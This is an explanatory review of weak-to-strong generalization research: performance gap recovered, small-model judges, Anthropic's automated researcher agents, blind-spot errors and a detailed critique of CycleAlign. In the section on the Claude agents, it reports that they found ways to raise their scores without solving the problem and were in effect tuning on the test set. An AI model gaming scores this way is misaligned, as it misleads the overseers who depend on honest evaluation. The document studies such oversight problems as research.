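Suppose a small model labels film reviews as positive or negative, getting most right but often mislabeling sarcastic ones. A larger model then trains on these labels. The larger model can already tell praise from criticism, sarcastic or not, from pretraining, and this distinction fits most of the labels. To fit the rest, it would have to learn which reviews the small model mislabels, a more complicated pattern that appears in fewer examples. With limited training, it mostly learns the simpler pattern and classifies many of the sarcastic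 reviews correctly. Imperfect labels are enough in this case because they only have to indicate which of the larger model's existing distinctions to use.

A student model can outperform a weaker supervisor only if it already represents the task. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Each checkpoint was trained to predict preferences using labels from a model with about a billion parameters. The earliest checkpoints (about the first 15 for Pythia) did not beat the supervisor. Later ones did, and then the improvement levelled off. A checkpoint's performance as a student correlated closely with how well a linear classifier could read the correct preferences from its internal activations. That correlation is partly built in, because the students were themselves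 linear classifiers on frozen activations.

The student must also fail to copy some of the errors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly when this happens for students that learn linearly, a much simpler case than fine-tuning a language model. In the most basic version, with errors measured as mean squares,

$$\text{supervisor's error} = \|e_{\parallel}\|^2 + \|e_{\perp}\|^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \|e_{\parallel}\|^2$$

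Here $e_{\parallel}$ is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent, $e_{\perp}$ is the part it cannot, and $A$ is the error the student would have after training on perfect labels. The student has a lower error than its supervisor if $\|e_{\perp}\|^2$ is larger than $A$. Suppose the supervisor's error is 5 and $A$ is 1. If the student cannot represent 4 of the 5, its error is 2. If it can represent all 5, its error is 6, which is higher than its supervisor's. Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce students with very different errors.

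A student that could represent all of its teacher's errors may still avoid learning them if training stops early enough, so adding more labels can do harm. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) emphasises that an intermediate number of teacher-labelled examples works best. It cites a 2025 study of distillation in which too many examples erased the student's advantage, even when the student was far more capable than its teacher.

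### Performance gap recovered

The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

"Weak" is the supervisor's score, and "ceiling" is the score the same student reaches when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60, the student scores 70 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student only matched its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

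PGR is measured from the supervisor's score, so it counts ability that the student had before training as a gain from the weak labels. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports average scores on five question-answering tests. A supervisor with one billion parameters scored 43.1 per cent. The student, with seven billion, scored 65.1 per cent before any training, 69.3 after training on weak labels and 73.8 after training on correct ones. Its PGR is 0.85, but the untrained student would already have had a PGR of 0.72. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure from the untrained student's score, which gives a recovery of 48 per cent of the possible gain.

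### OpenAI's experiments of 2023

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, so they used small models in place of the people. They fine-tuned each small pretrained model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest.

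| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Training models of intermediate size in turn |
| Predicting human preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the student on the text of the answers, without their labels |

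The confidence method adds a term to the loss that reinforces the student's own prediction, even when the weak label contradicts it. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. It did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for small students, whose predictions are less reliable.

No method worked on every task, and the results were poorest on reward modelling (predicting human preferences), the task closest to AI feedback. Training on the text of the answers raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) on that task by 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at a point chosen using the correct labels brought the PGR to between 30 and 40 per cent, but a developer who had those labels would not need a weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues did not explain why the results were so much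 worse for reward modelling than for the language tasks. They concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably scale poorly to models more capable than people.

The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, and when they were much larger than their supervisors, their accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. But larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to learn them.

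A developer can also try to remove the bad labels before training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each answer was correct, then kept the answers with the highest predicted chance of being right. With a one-billion-parameter supervisor, a 13-billion-parameter student trained on these answers reached 80.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.7 for randomly chosen weak labels and 81.2 for correct ones. Across eight pairings on question answering, students trained on the filtered labels did significantly worse than those trained on correct labels in only two.

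The filter needs correct labels from a related task, in this case a large public set of exam questions, and it worked less well when the task format changed. Iterative label refinement also deals with bad training data, but replaces poor answers instead of discarding them. Uzunoğlu and colleagues then used each trained student to supervise a larger one, which increased the gains. Unlike the weak teachers in MACPO, the original supervisor still learned nothing from its students.

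### Preference labels from a very small judge

Burns and colleagues trained reward models but did not use them to train a student to write. Tao and Li (2025) took that step in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*. They started with about 100,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used half of the pairs, with their human labels, to train a judge, OPT-125M, which has only 125 million parameters. The judge then labelled the other half by choosing the answer in each pair with the higher DPO reward, meaning the one whose probability its own preference training had raised more.

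The student trained first on the chosen answers by SFT and then on the pairs by DPO. A second student received the same pairs with the original human labels. A separate reward model, based on Mistral 7B, scored the answers that both students wrote to new prompts:

| Student's parameters | Labels from the 125-million judge | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| 2.7 billion | 5.59 | 5.39 |
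| 6.7 billion | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| 13 billion | 6.91 | 6.69 |

Students trained on the small judge's labels score higher in every row than those trained on human labels, but the lead is uncertain. When Tao and Li divided the data in five other ways, the smallest student averaged 4.81 with the judge's labels and 4.67 with human ones, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts and found the two kinds of student about equally good. These results support the claim that the judge's labels were as good as the human ones for this purpose, but not that they were better.

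The judge's size made little difference. The 1.3-billion-parameter student scored 4.78 with labels from a judge of its own size and 4.91 with labels from the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. It scored only 4.52 with GPT-4's labels, but this comparison favours the smaller judges, because they were trained on about 50,000 of the dataset's human labels and GPT-4 was only prompted. Training on the task seems to have mattered more than general ability.

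It is surprising that this worked, because the judge's labels matched the human labels on only 60.6 per cent of pairs, and guessing would give 50. For comparison, Tao and Li reversed 39.4 per cent of the human labels at random. The student's score fell to 3.91, so the judge's disagreements did far less damage than the same number of random errors. Most of the judge's disagreements were on pairs of similar quality, where a wrong label does little harm, while random reversals also affect pairs in which one answer is clearly better. In 44.3 per cent of the disputed pairs, the scoring model rated the judge's choice higher.

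In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, by contrast, systematic errors were worse than random ones. The systematic errors rewarded a feature unrelated to correctness, whereas this judge's errors were mostly on close calls. Another possible explanation is that the judge and the scoring model share a bias that human raters lack, such as one toward fuller answers, which would make the judge's labels look better than they are. Tao and Li found much the same result with two other reward models, but reward models can share biases, and no people rated the answers.

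Tao and Li present their results as a challenge to Burns and colleagues, who had found a large gap between weak and human labels, but the two studies used different measures. Burns and colleagues measured how often a student predicts the human label on a new pair, while Tao and Li used a reward model to score what the student writes. A student can do poorly on the first measure and well on the second if the human labels are unreliable, as Tao and Li believe. Their judge also depended on human labels. With a sixteenth of the data labelled by people, the student scored 4.31, against 4.37 with human labels. The most practical reading is that a small model can extend a modest number of human judgements to a much larger dataset.

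### Claude agents search for better methods

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

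One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, looks for labels on which the supervisor and the student's internal activations agree. It has five steps:

1. Show the student each pair of answers in both orders. Without using any labels, fit a probe (a small classifier that reads the student's activations) whose verdicts stay consistent when the order changes. Repeat this for each layer of the model and keep the probe that fits best.
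2. Decide which of the probe's two outputs means "better". Consistency alone cannot settle this, so choose the meaning that matches the weak labels more often.
3. Give each example a weight. If the probe and the weak label agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, it is a small fraction of the lower one.
4. Draw a new training set according to these weights and fine-tune the student on it once, using the weak labels.
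5. Make small random changes to the student's trainable weights, and move towards the changes that make its verdicts more confident and more consistent when the answers swap places. This step uses no labels.

The method repeats these steps from 16 random starting points and averages the predictions after discarding the extremes. Suppose the probe is 90 per cent confident, the supervisor is 70 per cent confident and the fraction for disagreements is 0.05. The example gets a weight of 0.9 if they agree and 0.035 if they don't, so the student sees it about 26 times as often when they agree. Much of the information comes from the student itself, as in self-training. The weak labels mainly direct how that information is used and filter out doubtful cases.

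A second method, with a PGR of 0.78, keeps all the examples but replaces each label with an estimated probability. It begins by asking the untrained student to compare each pair under several prompts and in both orders, which gives an initial probability $P(y)$ that answer $y$ is the better one. It then fits a model of the supervisor's mistakes. This model estimates how often the supervisor would give the label $w$ if $y$ were truly better, and allows the rate to vary with the supervisor's confidence and with how steady the student's own comparisons are. Bayes' rule combines the two:

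$$P(y \mid w) \propto P(w \mid y)\,P(y)$$

Suppose the student's comparisons favour answer A with a probability of 0.6, but the supervisor chooses B. For pairs like this one, the error model estimates that the supervisor chooses B 30 per cent of the time when A is better and 70 per cent of the time when B is better. The new probability for A is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.3}{0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.7} \approx 0.39$$

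The supervisor has narrowly changed the verdict. If its choices were close to random for such pairs, the probability would stay near 0.6. The student trains on the new labels, the method uses its improved predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's errors, and the cycle runs twice. The method is still one-way because the supervisor never changes, although the labels change with the student's predictions.

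The results did not always carry over to other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, where it relied on the student's poor initial judgements.

Wen and colleagues also tried the error-model method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production preference data and training systems. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They attribute this to the model's initial comparisons, which were too weak to correct many labels, and suspect that letting the model reason before choosing would help. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the most effective method, but the full account identifies it as the one that scored 0.78. The trial therefore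 provides little evidence about the methods that reached 0.93 and 0.97.

The comparison with the human researchers also needs some care, because they were tuning known methods and had far less time than the agents' 800 hours. The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, so they were in effect tuning on the test set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. They also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it detected. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence than the 0.97, because the methods were developed on chat data and only their settings could change for these tasks.

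### New preferences and confident mistakes

A reward model often has to score answers unlike those it trained on. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained students on weak labels from one preference dataset and tested them on others of the same general kind. For example, a student might learn helpfulness from one dataset and be tested on another with different prompts and instructions to raters. The supervisors had one to two billion parameters and the students eight billion, from the Llama and Qwen families.

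Students trained on weak labels in the ordinary way scored an average of 1.01 percentage points below the ceiling on the dataset they had trained on and 6.37 points below it on other datasets. Only 1.15 of those 6.37 points were due to the weak labels. The other 5.22 remained when students trained on the dataset's original labels, so most of the loss came from the change of dataset. Ordinary students still beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 transfers to a new dataset, a better record than the paper's title suggests, and in 9 of 12 cases on the datasets they had trained on.

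Le and colleagues' remedy, ANCHOR, adds a penalty when the student's internal activations move away from those of a frozen copy of the original model. The idea is that pretraining gives the student general knowledge of what makes an answer good, which fine-tuning on one dataset can overwrite. The penalty reduced the average shortfall on new datasets to 5.45 points and the part due to weak labels to 0.23. It did not help everywhere, and one Qwen student was still 2.61 points worse than its supervisor on a new dataset.

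PGR can mislead when the supervisor is nearly as accurate as the ceiling. In one case from these experiments, a gain of 1.72 points gave a PGR of 6.6 because the ceiling was only about a quarter of a point above the supervisor. When the gap is that small, the plain difference in accuracy is more informative.

Average accuracy can also hide where the errors fall. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for cases in which the student is confidently wrong and the supervisor is unsure. They call this "blind-spot deception", although the measure involves no intent to deceive. In their main test, the student gives the correct answer less than a 25 per cent chance while the supervisor gives it between 25 and 75. The table shows the share of the student's errors that met this description on two safety datasets, with Llama models in both roles:

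| Supervisor's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SFT | RLAIF | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| RLHF | SFT | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| RLHF | RLAIF | 45.7% | 7.3% |

With the same supervisor, the RLAIF student always had a larger share of these errors than the SFT student. On PKU-SafeRLHF, RLAIF students had a larger share with an RLHF supervisor than with an SFT supervisor, but on HH-RLHF they had a smaller share.

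Osooli and colleagues propose using the variation in a student's confidence across examples as an early warning sign. Its rank correlation with the share of blind-spot errors was 0.929, and 0.893 after they removed the most extreme case. But there are only eight settings, and the two quantities are linked by construction, because a student whose confidence always stays near 50 per cent cannot be confidently wrong. The SFT students on PKU-SafeRLHF were close to this, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. The researchers treat the correlation as exploratory and have not tested whether reducing the variation would make a student safer.

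### How far a small model stands in for a person

These experiments use small models to stand in for people supervising models more capable than themselves, but a small model makes different mistakes from a person. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it may become very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. It has had much less practice predicting a small model's errors. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that a small model's errors may be unusually easy for a student to avoid copying. If so, the encouraging finding that larger students copy fewer errors might not hold with human supervisors.

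Burns and colleagues also point out that pretraining data already contains human-level work on many of the test tasks, so weak labels may only have to elicit what the student has already learned from it. A model with abilities beyond any human's would have learned some of them in other ways, and weak labels might not elicit those as easily. To partly address this, they had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise a vision model pretrained only on unlabeled images, and the student did much better than AlexNet. As a more direct check, they suggest having eight- or nine-year-old children label data for the strongest models and seeing whether the results resemble those with small models as supervisors.

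In other respects a small model is a worse supervisor than a person would be. In most of these studies, a fixed small model only gives one label per example, while a person could also look up a fact, run a program, ask the student to explain its answer or get a second model to criticise that answer.

The hardest difference to remove is that the researchers had correct labels. They needed these to calculate PGR, and the Claude agents used PGR scores to decide which ideas to pursue. Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data cannot always replace correct labels. They construct two situations in which the supervisor gives the same labels to the same data, but training on those labels reduces the squared error by 3 in one and increases it by 1 in the other. A developer could tell the two apart with a limited number of correct labels, but even those may be unavailable for a task that no person can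 do reliably. The developer would then have to choose a method on tasks with known answers and trust it on the others. The failures on code and in the production trial show that a method chosen this way can fail.

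## CycleAlign: two models rank the same answers

None of the weak supervisors in these experiments learned from the students they trained. In *CycleAlign*, Hong, Tu and colleagues (2023) made an early explicit proposal to let the student influence the judge too. They kept the usual arrangement in which the judge is the stronger model, with ChatGPT as the judge and two open seven-billion-parameter models as the students. They argued that one-way transfer has a bottleneck because the student's answers become harder to rank as it improves, and a judge that gets no extra help ranks them less accurately.

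OpenAI does not release ChatGPT's weights, so the researchers could not retrain it and changed its prompt instead. The prompt contained worked examples of rankings, and the student's own ranking of its answers helped determine which new examples were added.

### One cycle

Each cycle has five steps:

1. The student writes several answers to a prompt.
2. ChatGPT receives the prompt, the answers, short definitions of harmlessness and helpfulness, and the in-context demonstrations collected so far. It ranks the answers from best to worst and then writes an answer of its own.
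3. The researchers compute how probable the student finds each of its answers, and sort the answers by probability. This order counts as the student's ranking.
4. They train the student on ChatGPT's ranking and on the answer that ChatGPT wrote.
5. They extract the part of the ranking on which the two models agree and add it to ChatGPT's prompt as a new demonstration.

The cycle runs up to five times per prompt and stops early if the two rankings match completely. ChatGPT both ranks the answers and writes some of the text the student model learns from.

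The prompt always includes the same demonstration, which Hong and colleagues put together by hand from answers by ChatGPT and by people. It ranks four answers to the question of how to make a lot of money in a short time. The best answer recommends freelancing or starting a small business. The second suggests travelling to the future to learn the winning lottery numbers, and the third suggests drinking a lot of wine and crying in the street until people offer money. The worst suggests robbery, fraud and selling drugs. The example makes clear that a useless answer ranks above a harmful one, which the two definitions leave open.

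The later demonstrations come from the student's answers. Because the cycles repeat on a single prompt, a new demonstration can include ChatGPT's own ranking of earlier answers to that prompt.

### The agreement rule

To find where the two rankings agree, the researchers take their longest common subsequence, the longest list of answers that appear in the same order in both, whether or not they are next to each other. If several lists are equally long, they keep the one whose answers ChatGPT ranked highest.

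Suppose the student writes four answers, numbered 0 to 3. ChatGPT ranks them [2, 0, 3, 1] and the student ranks them [0, 2, 3, 1]. The models disagree only about whether 0 or 2 is better. A common subsequence can't contain both of those answers, so the two longest are [2, 3, 1] and [0, 3, 1]. ChatGPT put answer 2 first, so the rule selects [2, 3, 1]. The new demonstration contains the prompt, those three answers and their ranking.

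Hong and colleagues assume that ChatGPT's ranking is usually more accurate than the student's. They expect the student's ranking to become more useful during training, as its probabilities come closer to human preferences. At the start, the ranking's usefulness is doubtful because a pretrained model gives high probability to text that resembles its training data, even if that text is unhelpful or harmful.

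The rule gives the student less influence than the word "agreement" suggests. A common subsequence is by definition part of ChatGPT's ranking, so every new demonstration repeats an order ChatGPT has already given. The student can remove an answer from the example, but it cannot reverse a pair that ChatGPT got wrong. If ChatGPT ranks a long, empty answer above a better one and the student also assigns the empty answer a higher probability, the mistake goes into the prompt as an example. If the student ranks the two the other way, the rule drops one of them and ChatGPT receives no correction.

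The student's ranking is not independent of ChatGPT's either, because training pushes the student's probabilities towards ChatGPT's order. The two rankings will therefore tend to agree more often, even where ChatGPT is wrong. Some agreement also occurs by chance, since two random rankings of three answers put at least one pair in the same order five times in six.

### What the student trains on

CycleAlign can use either of two existing losses for learning from rankings. One is called RRHF, and penalises the student when it gives a worse answer a higher probability than a better one. The other is preference ranking optimization (PRO), which Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, had published a few months earlier. (This is a different group from the one that measured the generation–verification gap.) With PRO, the full loss for a ranking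 of $n$ answers $y^1 \succ y^2 \succ \dots \succ y^n$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{e^{q_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} e^{q_i}} \;-\; \lambda\, q_1, \qquad q_k = \frac{1}{|y^k|}\log \pi_\theta(y^k \mid x)$$

Here $q_k$ is the average log-probability per token that the student gives to the answer in place $k$, and $|y^k|$ is that answer's length in tokens. The sum extends the Bradley–Terry model to longer rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best answer, then of the best of the rest, and so on. With two answers, the sum reduces to a single comparison. The last term is the ordinary SFT loss on the top answer, weighted by $\lambda$. Unlike DPO, the loss has no reference model to keep the student near its starting point.

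Suppose the student gives three answers average log-probabilities of −1.2, −1.0 and −1.5, listed in ChatGPT's order of preference. The student's modelled chance of choosing ChatGPT's first answer from all three is 0.34, and its chance of then choosing the second over the third is 0.62. Their negative logarithms are 1.09 and 0.47, so the ranking part of the loss is 1.56. The SFT part is 1.2 before weighting.

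Hong and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to $(l-1)^2$, where $l$ is the number of candidate answers. They used three answers, so $\lambda$ was 4. Song, Yu and colleagues had used $0.05(l-1)^2$, which would be 0.2 for three answers. In the example, as the student's average log-probability for the top answer rises, the ranking part falls at a rate of 0.66, and its rate can never exceed 1. The SFT part falls at a rate of 4, so the pressure to reproduce the top answer comes mostly from copying.

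ChatGPT probably wrote the top-ranked answer. The prompt asks it for a more harmless and helpful answer than the student's, and the paper describes this answer as the one used for SFT, so it presumably ranks first. If so, even the ranking part of the training partly teaches the student to prefer ChatGPT's text to its own, much as SPIN teaches a model to prefer the answers in its dataset.

Song, Yu and colleagues' results indicate how much a strong model's text can contribute. They trained LLaMA-7B on the human comparisons in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, and added a third answer to each pair. When Alpaca, a weaker model than ChatGPT, wrote the extra answer, PRO scored 58.72 on their reward model. When ChatGPT wrote it, PRO scored 67.97. RRHF gained 7.73 points from the same change and DPO gained 4.83. CycleAlign's experiments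 include no run without ChatGPT's written answers, so they do not separate the benefit of its rankings from that of its text. This is a serious omission because Sharma and colleagues found that copying can match feedback.

### The results

Hong and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model from Meta, and Alpaca-7B, a version of it already fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of following instructions. They used only about 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, because performance had stabilised by then, and a single graphics processor. An open reward model with 6.9 billion parameters scored the answers to the test prompts. One part of the test set concerns harmlessness and three parts concern helpfulness:

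| Model | Harmless | Helpful, base | Helpful, online | Helpful, rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA before training | 53.59 | 33.25 | 40.48 | 36.23 | 40.67 |
| LLaMA with PRO | 72.86 | 64.05 | 65.56 | 66.44 | 67.40 |
| LLaMA with CycleAlign | 70.62 | 66.49 | 67.67 | 68.50 | 68.41 |
| Alpaca before training | 52.77 | 53.85 | 55.30 | 55.43 | 54.26 |
| Alpaca with PRO | 73.13 | 64.56 | 65.60 | 66.51 | 67.64 |
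| Alpaca with CycleAlign | 71.32 | 67.89 | 66.53 | 68.92 | 68.97 |
| ChatGPT | 72.19 | 68.28 | 69.85 | 71.02 | 70.43 |

The CycleAlign rows are for students trained with PRO's loss. Both students improved a lot and finished within about two points of ChatGPT. CycleAlign scored 1.01 points higher than PRO with LLaMA and 1.33 points higher with Alpaca. It did better than PRO on all three kinds of helpfulness but worse on harmlessness.

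The paper misstates two of the differences. It gives Alpaca's total gain as 1.27 instead of 1.33, and LLaMA's loss on harmlessness as 1.98 instead of 2.24. The scores appear to be right, because each total matches the average of its four parts, weighted by the number of test prompts in each.

The paper's largest advertised gain is over RRHF. LLaMA scored 63.12 with RRHF and 68.43 with CycleAlign using RRHF's loss, a difference of 5.31 points. But the 63.12 comes from Song, Yu and colleagues, whose evaluation gave lower scores to the same untrained models:

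| Untrained model | Score in the PRO paper | Score in the CycleAlign paper |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 38.94 | 40.67 |
| Alpaca | 52.72 | 54.26 |
| ChatGLM | 61.27 | 63.85 |
| ChatGPT | 68.48 | 70.43 |

The shift is between 1.5 and 2.6 points. If it applies to trained models too, the real gain over RRHF is closer to three or four points than to five.

The same shift raises a doubt about the comparison with PRO, which Hong and colleagues reran themselves. Their PRO version of LLaMA scored 67.40. The original scored 67.97 under the harsher evaluation, which would be roughly 70 on CycleAlign's scale, higher than either CycleAlign student. This adjustment is rough, and the original PRO model was trained on far more prompts. It is reasonable to claim that CycleAlign needs much less data, but the claim that it beat the best previous method is weaker, because the rerun may have fallen short of the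 original.

### How much the updated demonstrations added

The comparisons with PRO and RRHF test CycleAlign as a whole, including the copied answers and the student's fresh samples. A separate experiment with Alpaca removed the demonstrations:

| Demonstrations in ChatGPT's prompt | Harmless | Helpful, base | Helpful, online | Helpful, rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made and updated | 71.32 | 67.89 | 66.53 | 68.92 | 68.97 |
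| Hand-made only | 71.77 | 65.37 | 64.99 | 66.34 | 67.36 |
| None | 71.96 | 64.37 | 64.03 | 65.93 | 66.88 |

Alpaca's total rose by 14.71 points over training. With no demonstrations it rose by 12.62 points, or 86 per cent of that gain. The hand-made demonstration added 0.48 points and the updated ones 1.61. Without the updated demonstrations, CycleAlign scored slightly below PRO, so its lead over PRO depends on them.

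A gain of 1.61 points is also smaller than it may look. Song, Yu and colleagues put their rewards through the logistic function, and CycleAlign's scores appear to use the same scale. If so, the gain for an answer with a near-average score is about 0.07 in the original units of reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone whose preferences matched the reward model's scores would then choose the better student model's answer about 52 per cent of the time.

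The paper gives no error bars. The test set has about 8,500 prompts, so the choice of prompts probably accounts for little of the difference. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern, since each student learned from only 1,000 prompts, one at a time, and from answers sampled at random. Several runs with different random seeds would show whether the 1.61-point difference is larger than this variation.

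Updated demonstrations raised the three helpfulness scores by 1.54 to 2.58 points but lowered the harmlessness score by 0.45. The reward model gave its highest harmlessness score to the student whose judge received no demonstrations.

Hong and colleagues support their explanation with a graph of ChatGPT's ranking accuracy. Its accuracy declined during training without the updated demonstrations, and fell much further without any demonstrations. They predicted this, and it is the most direct evidence that the demonstrations helped the judge as well as the student. But the human labels in HH-RLHF did not cover the new answers, and Hong and colleagues do not explain how they decided which rankings were correct. ChatGPT also ranked a different student's answers with each version of the prompt, and it can appear less accurate when a student's answers are closer in quality. A better test would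 have people rank one set of answers from late in training, then have ChatGPT rank the same set with each version of the prompt.

Even if the gain is real, the experiment doesn't show that the student's judgement caused it. Compared with the version that uses one fixed demonstration, the full method gives ChatGPT more examples, draws them from the student's recent answers, and filters them using the student's ranking. Two further runs could separate these effects. One would add ChatGPT's complete ranking to the prompt after each cycle and ignore the student's ranking. If it did as well as the full method, the agreement rule would be unnecessary. The other would add the same number of examples from the human comparisons in HH-RLHF, chosen before training. Feedback would then go only from ChatGPT to the student, and the examples would contain human judgements that ChatGPT had not made itself.

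As the researchers raised the maximum number of cycles, the average reward first rose and then fell. They chose a maximum of five because it gave the highest reward. They apparently measured this on the same four test subsets that they used for the main results, which would make those results slightly too favourable. They attribute the levelling-off to the growing number of demonstrations. But each extra cycle also trains the student again on the same prompt, with most of the weight on copying one answer, so the decline could be overfitting.

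### GPT-4 and human raters

Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4 and human raters compare the CycleAlign and PRO versions of Alpaca. The table shows how often CycleAlign won, tied and lost, in per cent:

| Test prompts | GPT-4 | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 70 / 1 / 29 | 69 / 9 / 22 |
| Helpful, base | 48 / 4 / 48 | 49 / 17 / 34 |
| Helpful, online | 46 / 12 / 42 | 44 / 15 / 41 |
| Helpful, rejection | 51 / 6 / 43 | 44 / 15 / 41 |

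On harmlessness, people preferred CycleAlign about three times as often as PRO, and GPT-4's judgments largely matched theirs. The reward model, however, scored PRO higher, at 73.13 against 71.32. Hong and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to errors in the reward model, which is plausible given how much more often people preferred CycleAlign.

But the reward model is also the only measure used in the experiment on demonstrations. If its harmlessness scores are wrong when comparing CycleAlign with PRO, they may also be wrong when comparing two versions of CycleAlign. The updated demonstrations could have made the student more harmless, contrary to the scores, or had no effect. Nobody asked people to compare students trained with and without the updated demonstrations, though the two-way claim depends on that comparison.

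On helpfulness, the human results are much closer. According to the paper's text, CycleAlign was markedly better on the "base" prompts when GPT-4 judged and on the "rejection" prompts when people judged. But the table shows an exact tie for GPT-4 on the base prompts and a human margin of 44 to 41 on the rejection prompts. The larger margins are from people on the base prompts and from GPT-4 on the rejection prompts, so the text probably swaps the two judges. If each row represents 100 comparisons, as the whole percentages suggest, the three-point human margin could easily be chance.

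Length may explain part of the preference for CycleAlign. Its answers are considerably longer in both of the paper's sample comparisons. When asked about laundering or counterfeiting money, the PRO model declines in two sentences. The CycleAlign model also declines, then warns of serious consequences and suggests finding a job, starting a business or investing. Raters will disagree about whether the additions are helpful or just padding. The researchers shuffled the order of the answers for GPT-4 but did not correct for length.

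### Whether examples make better judges

Other researchers have continued to combine teacher and student in repeated training, as in *TS-Align* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a collaborative framework for fine-tuning a model over several rounds. CycleAlign's mechanism depends on the narrower claim that a judge ranks answers more accurately when its prompt contains more examples. Hong and colleagues took this claim from earlier work on language models in general, and later studies have tested it on judges, with mixed results.

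Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test, *AltRA-Test*, of whether models could replace human annotators, using 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. They repeatedly drew three human labels for each item, swapped one for the model's label, and measured agreement among the three. A model passed if the swap did not increase disagreement by more than about a tenth. Across 201 combinations of model and dataset, models passed 37.3 per cent of the time with no examples and 35.3 per cent with a few. Taking a majority vote over different kinds of prompt raised the pass rate to 41.3 per cent.

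The averages hide differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 13 of 20 datasets without examples and on 16 with them, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna went from seven of 17 to five. When Omar and colleagues varied the number of examples, the effect again depended on the dataset. A developer therefore can't assume that examples will help a particular judge. But pass or fail is a coarse measure and could miss small improvements like those CycleAlign reports.

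Examples seem to do little to reduce a judge's preference for its own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared judges with and without examples in six pairings of instruction-tuned models and reported that the share of comparisons won by the judge's own answers never changed by more than four percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, preferred its own answers to those of its pretrained version 82 per cent of the time without examples and 78 per cent with them.

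Prompts with examples can also change the kind of mistake a judge makes without changing the number of mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers to difficult questions, with the correct answers supplied. The models were right 96.5 per cent of the time on average, and longer prompts with examples hardly changed this. But the share of their errors in which they accepted a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points. In training, that could matter more than accuracy, because a student model can learn to exploit a judge that accepts wrong answers. On ratings of toxicity, which are more subjective, the detailed prompts raised agreement with people from 0.910 to 0.941 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The detailed prompts also contained fuller instructions, so the examples may not have caused these changes.

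The study closest to CycleAlign's task used the same dataset. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, asked 32 trained annotators to compare answers from HH-RLHF, with "neutral" as a third option. They then had four models predict each annotator's choices, using examples of that person's earlier judgements. Guessing would be right a third of the time. These are the percentages of correct predictions, averaged over the models and over several ways of presenting the examples:

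| Examples in the prompt | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.2 | 49.6 |
| 1 | 44.4 | 49.1 |
| 2 | 47.2 | 51.1 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
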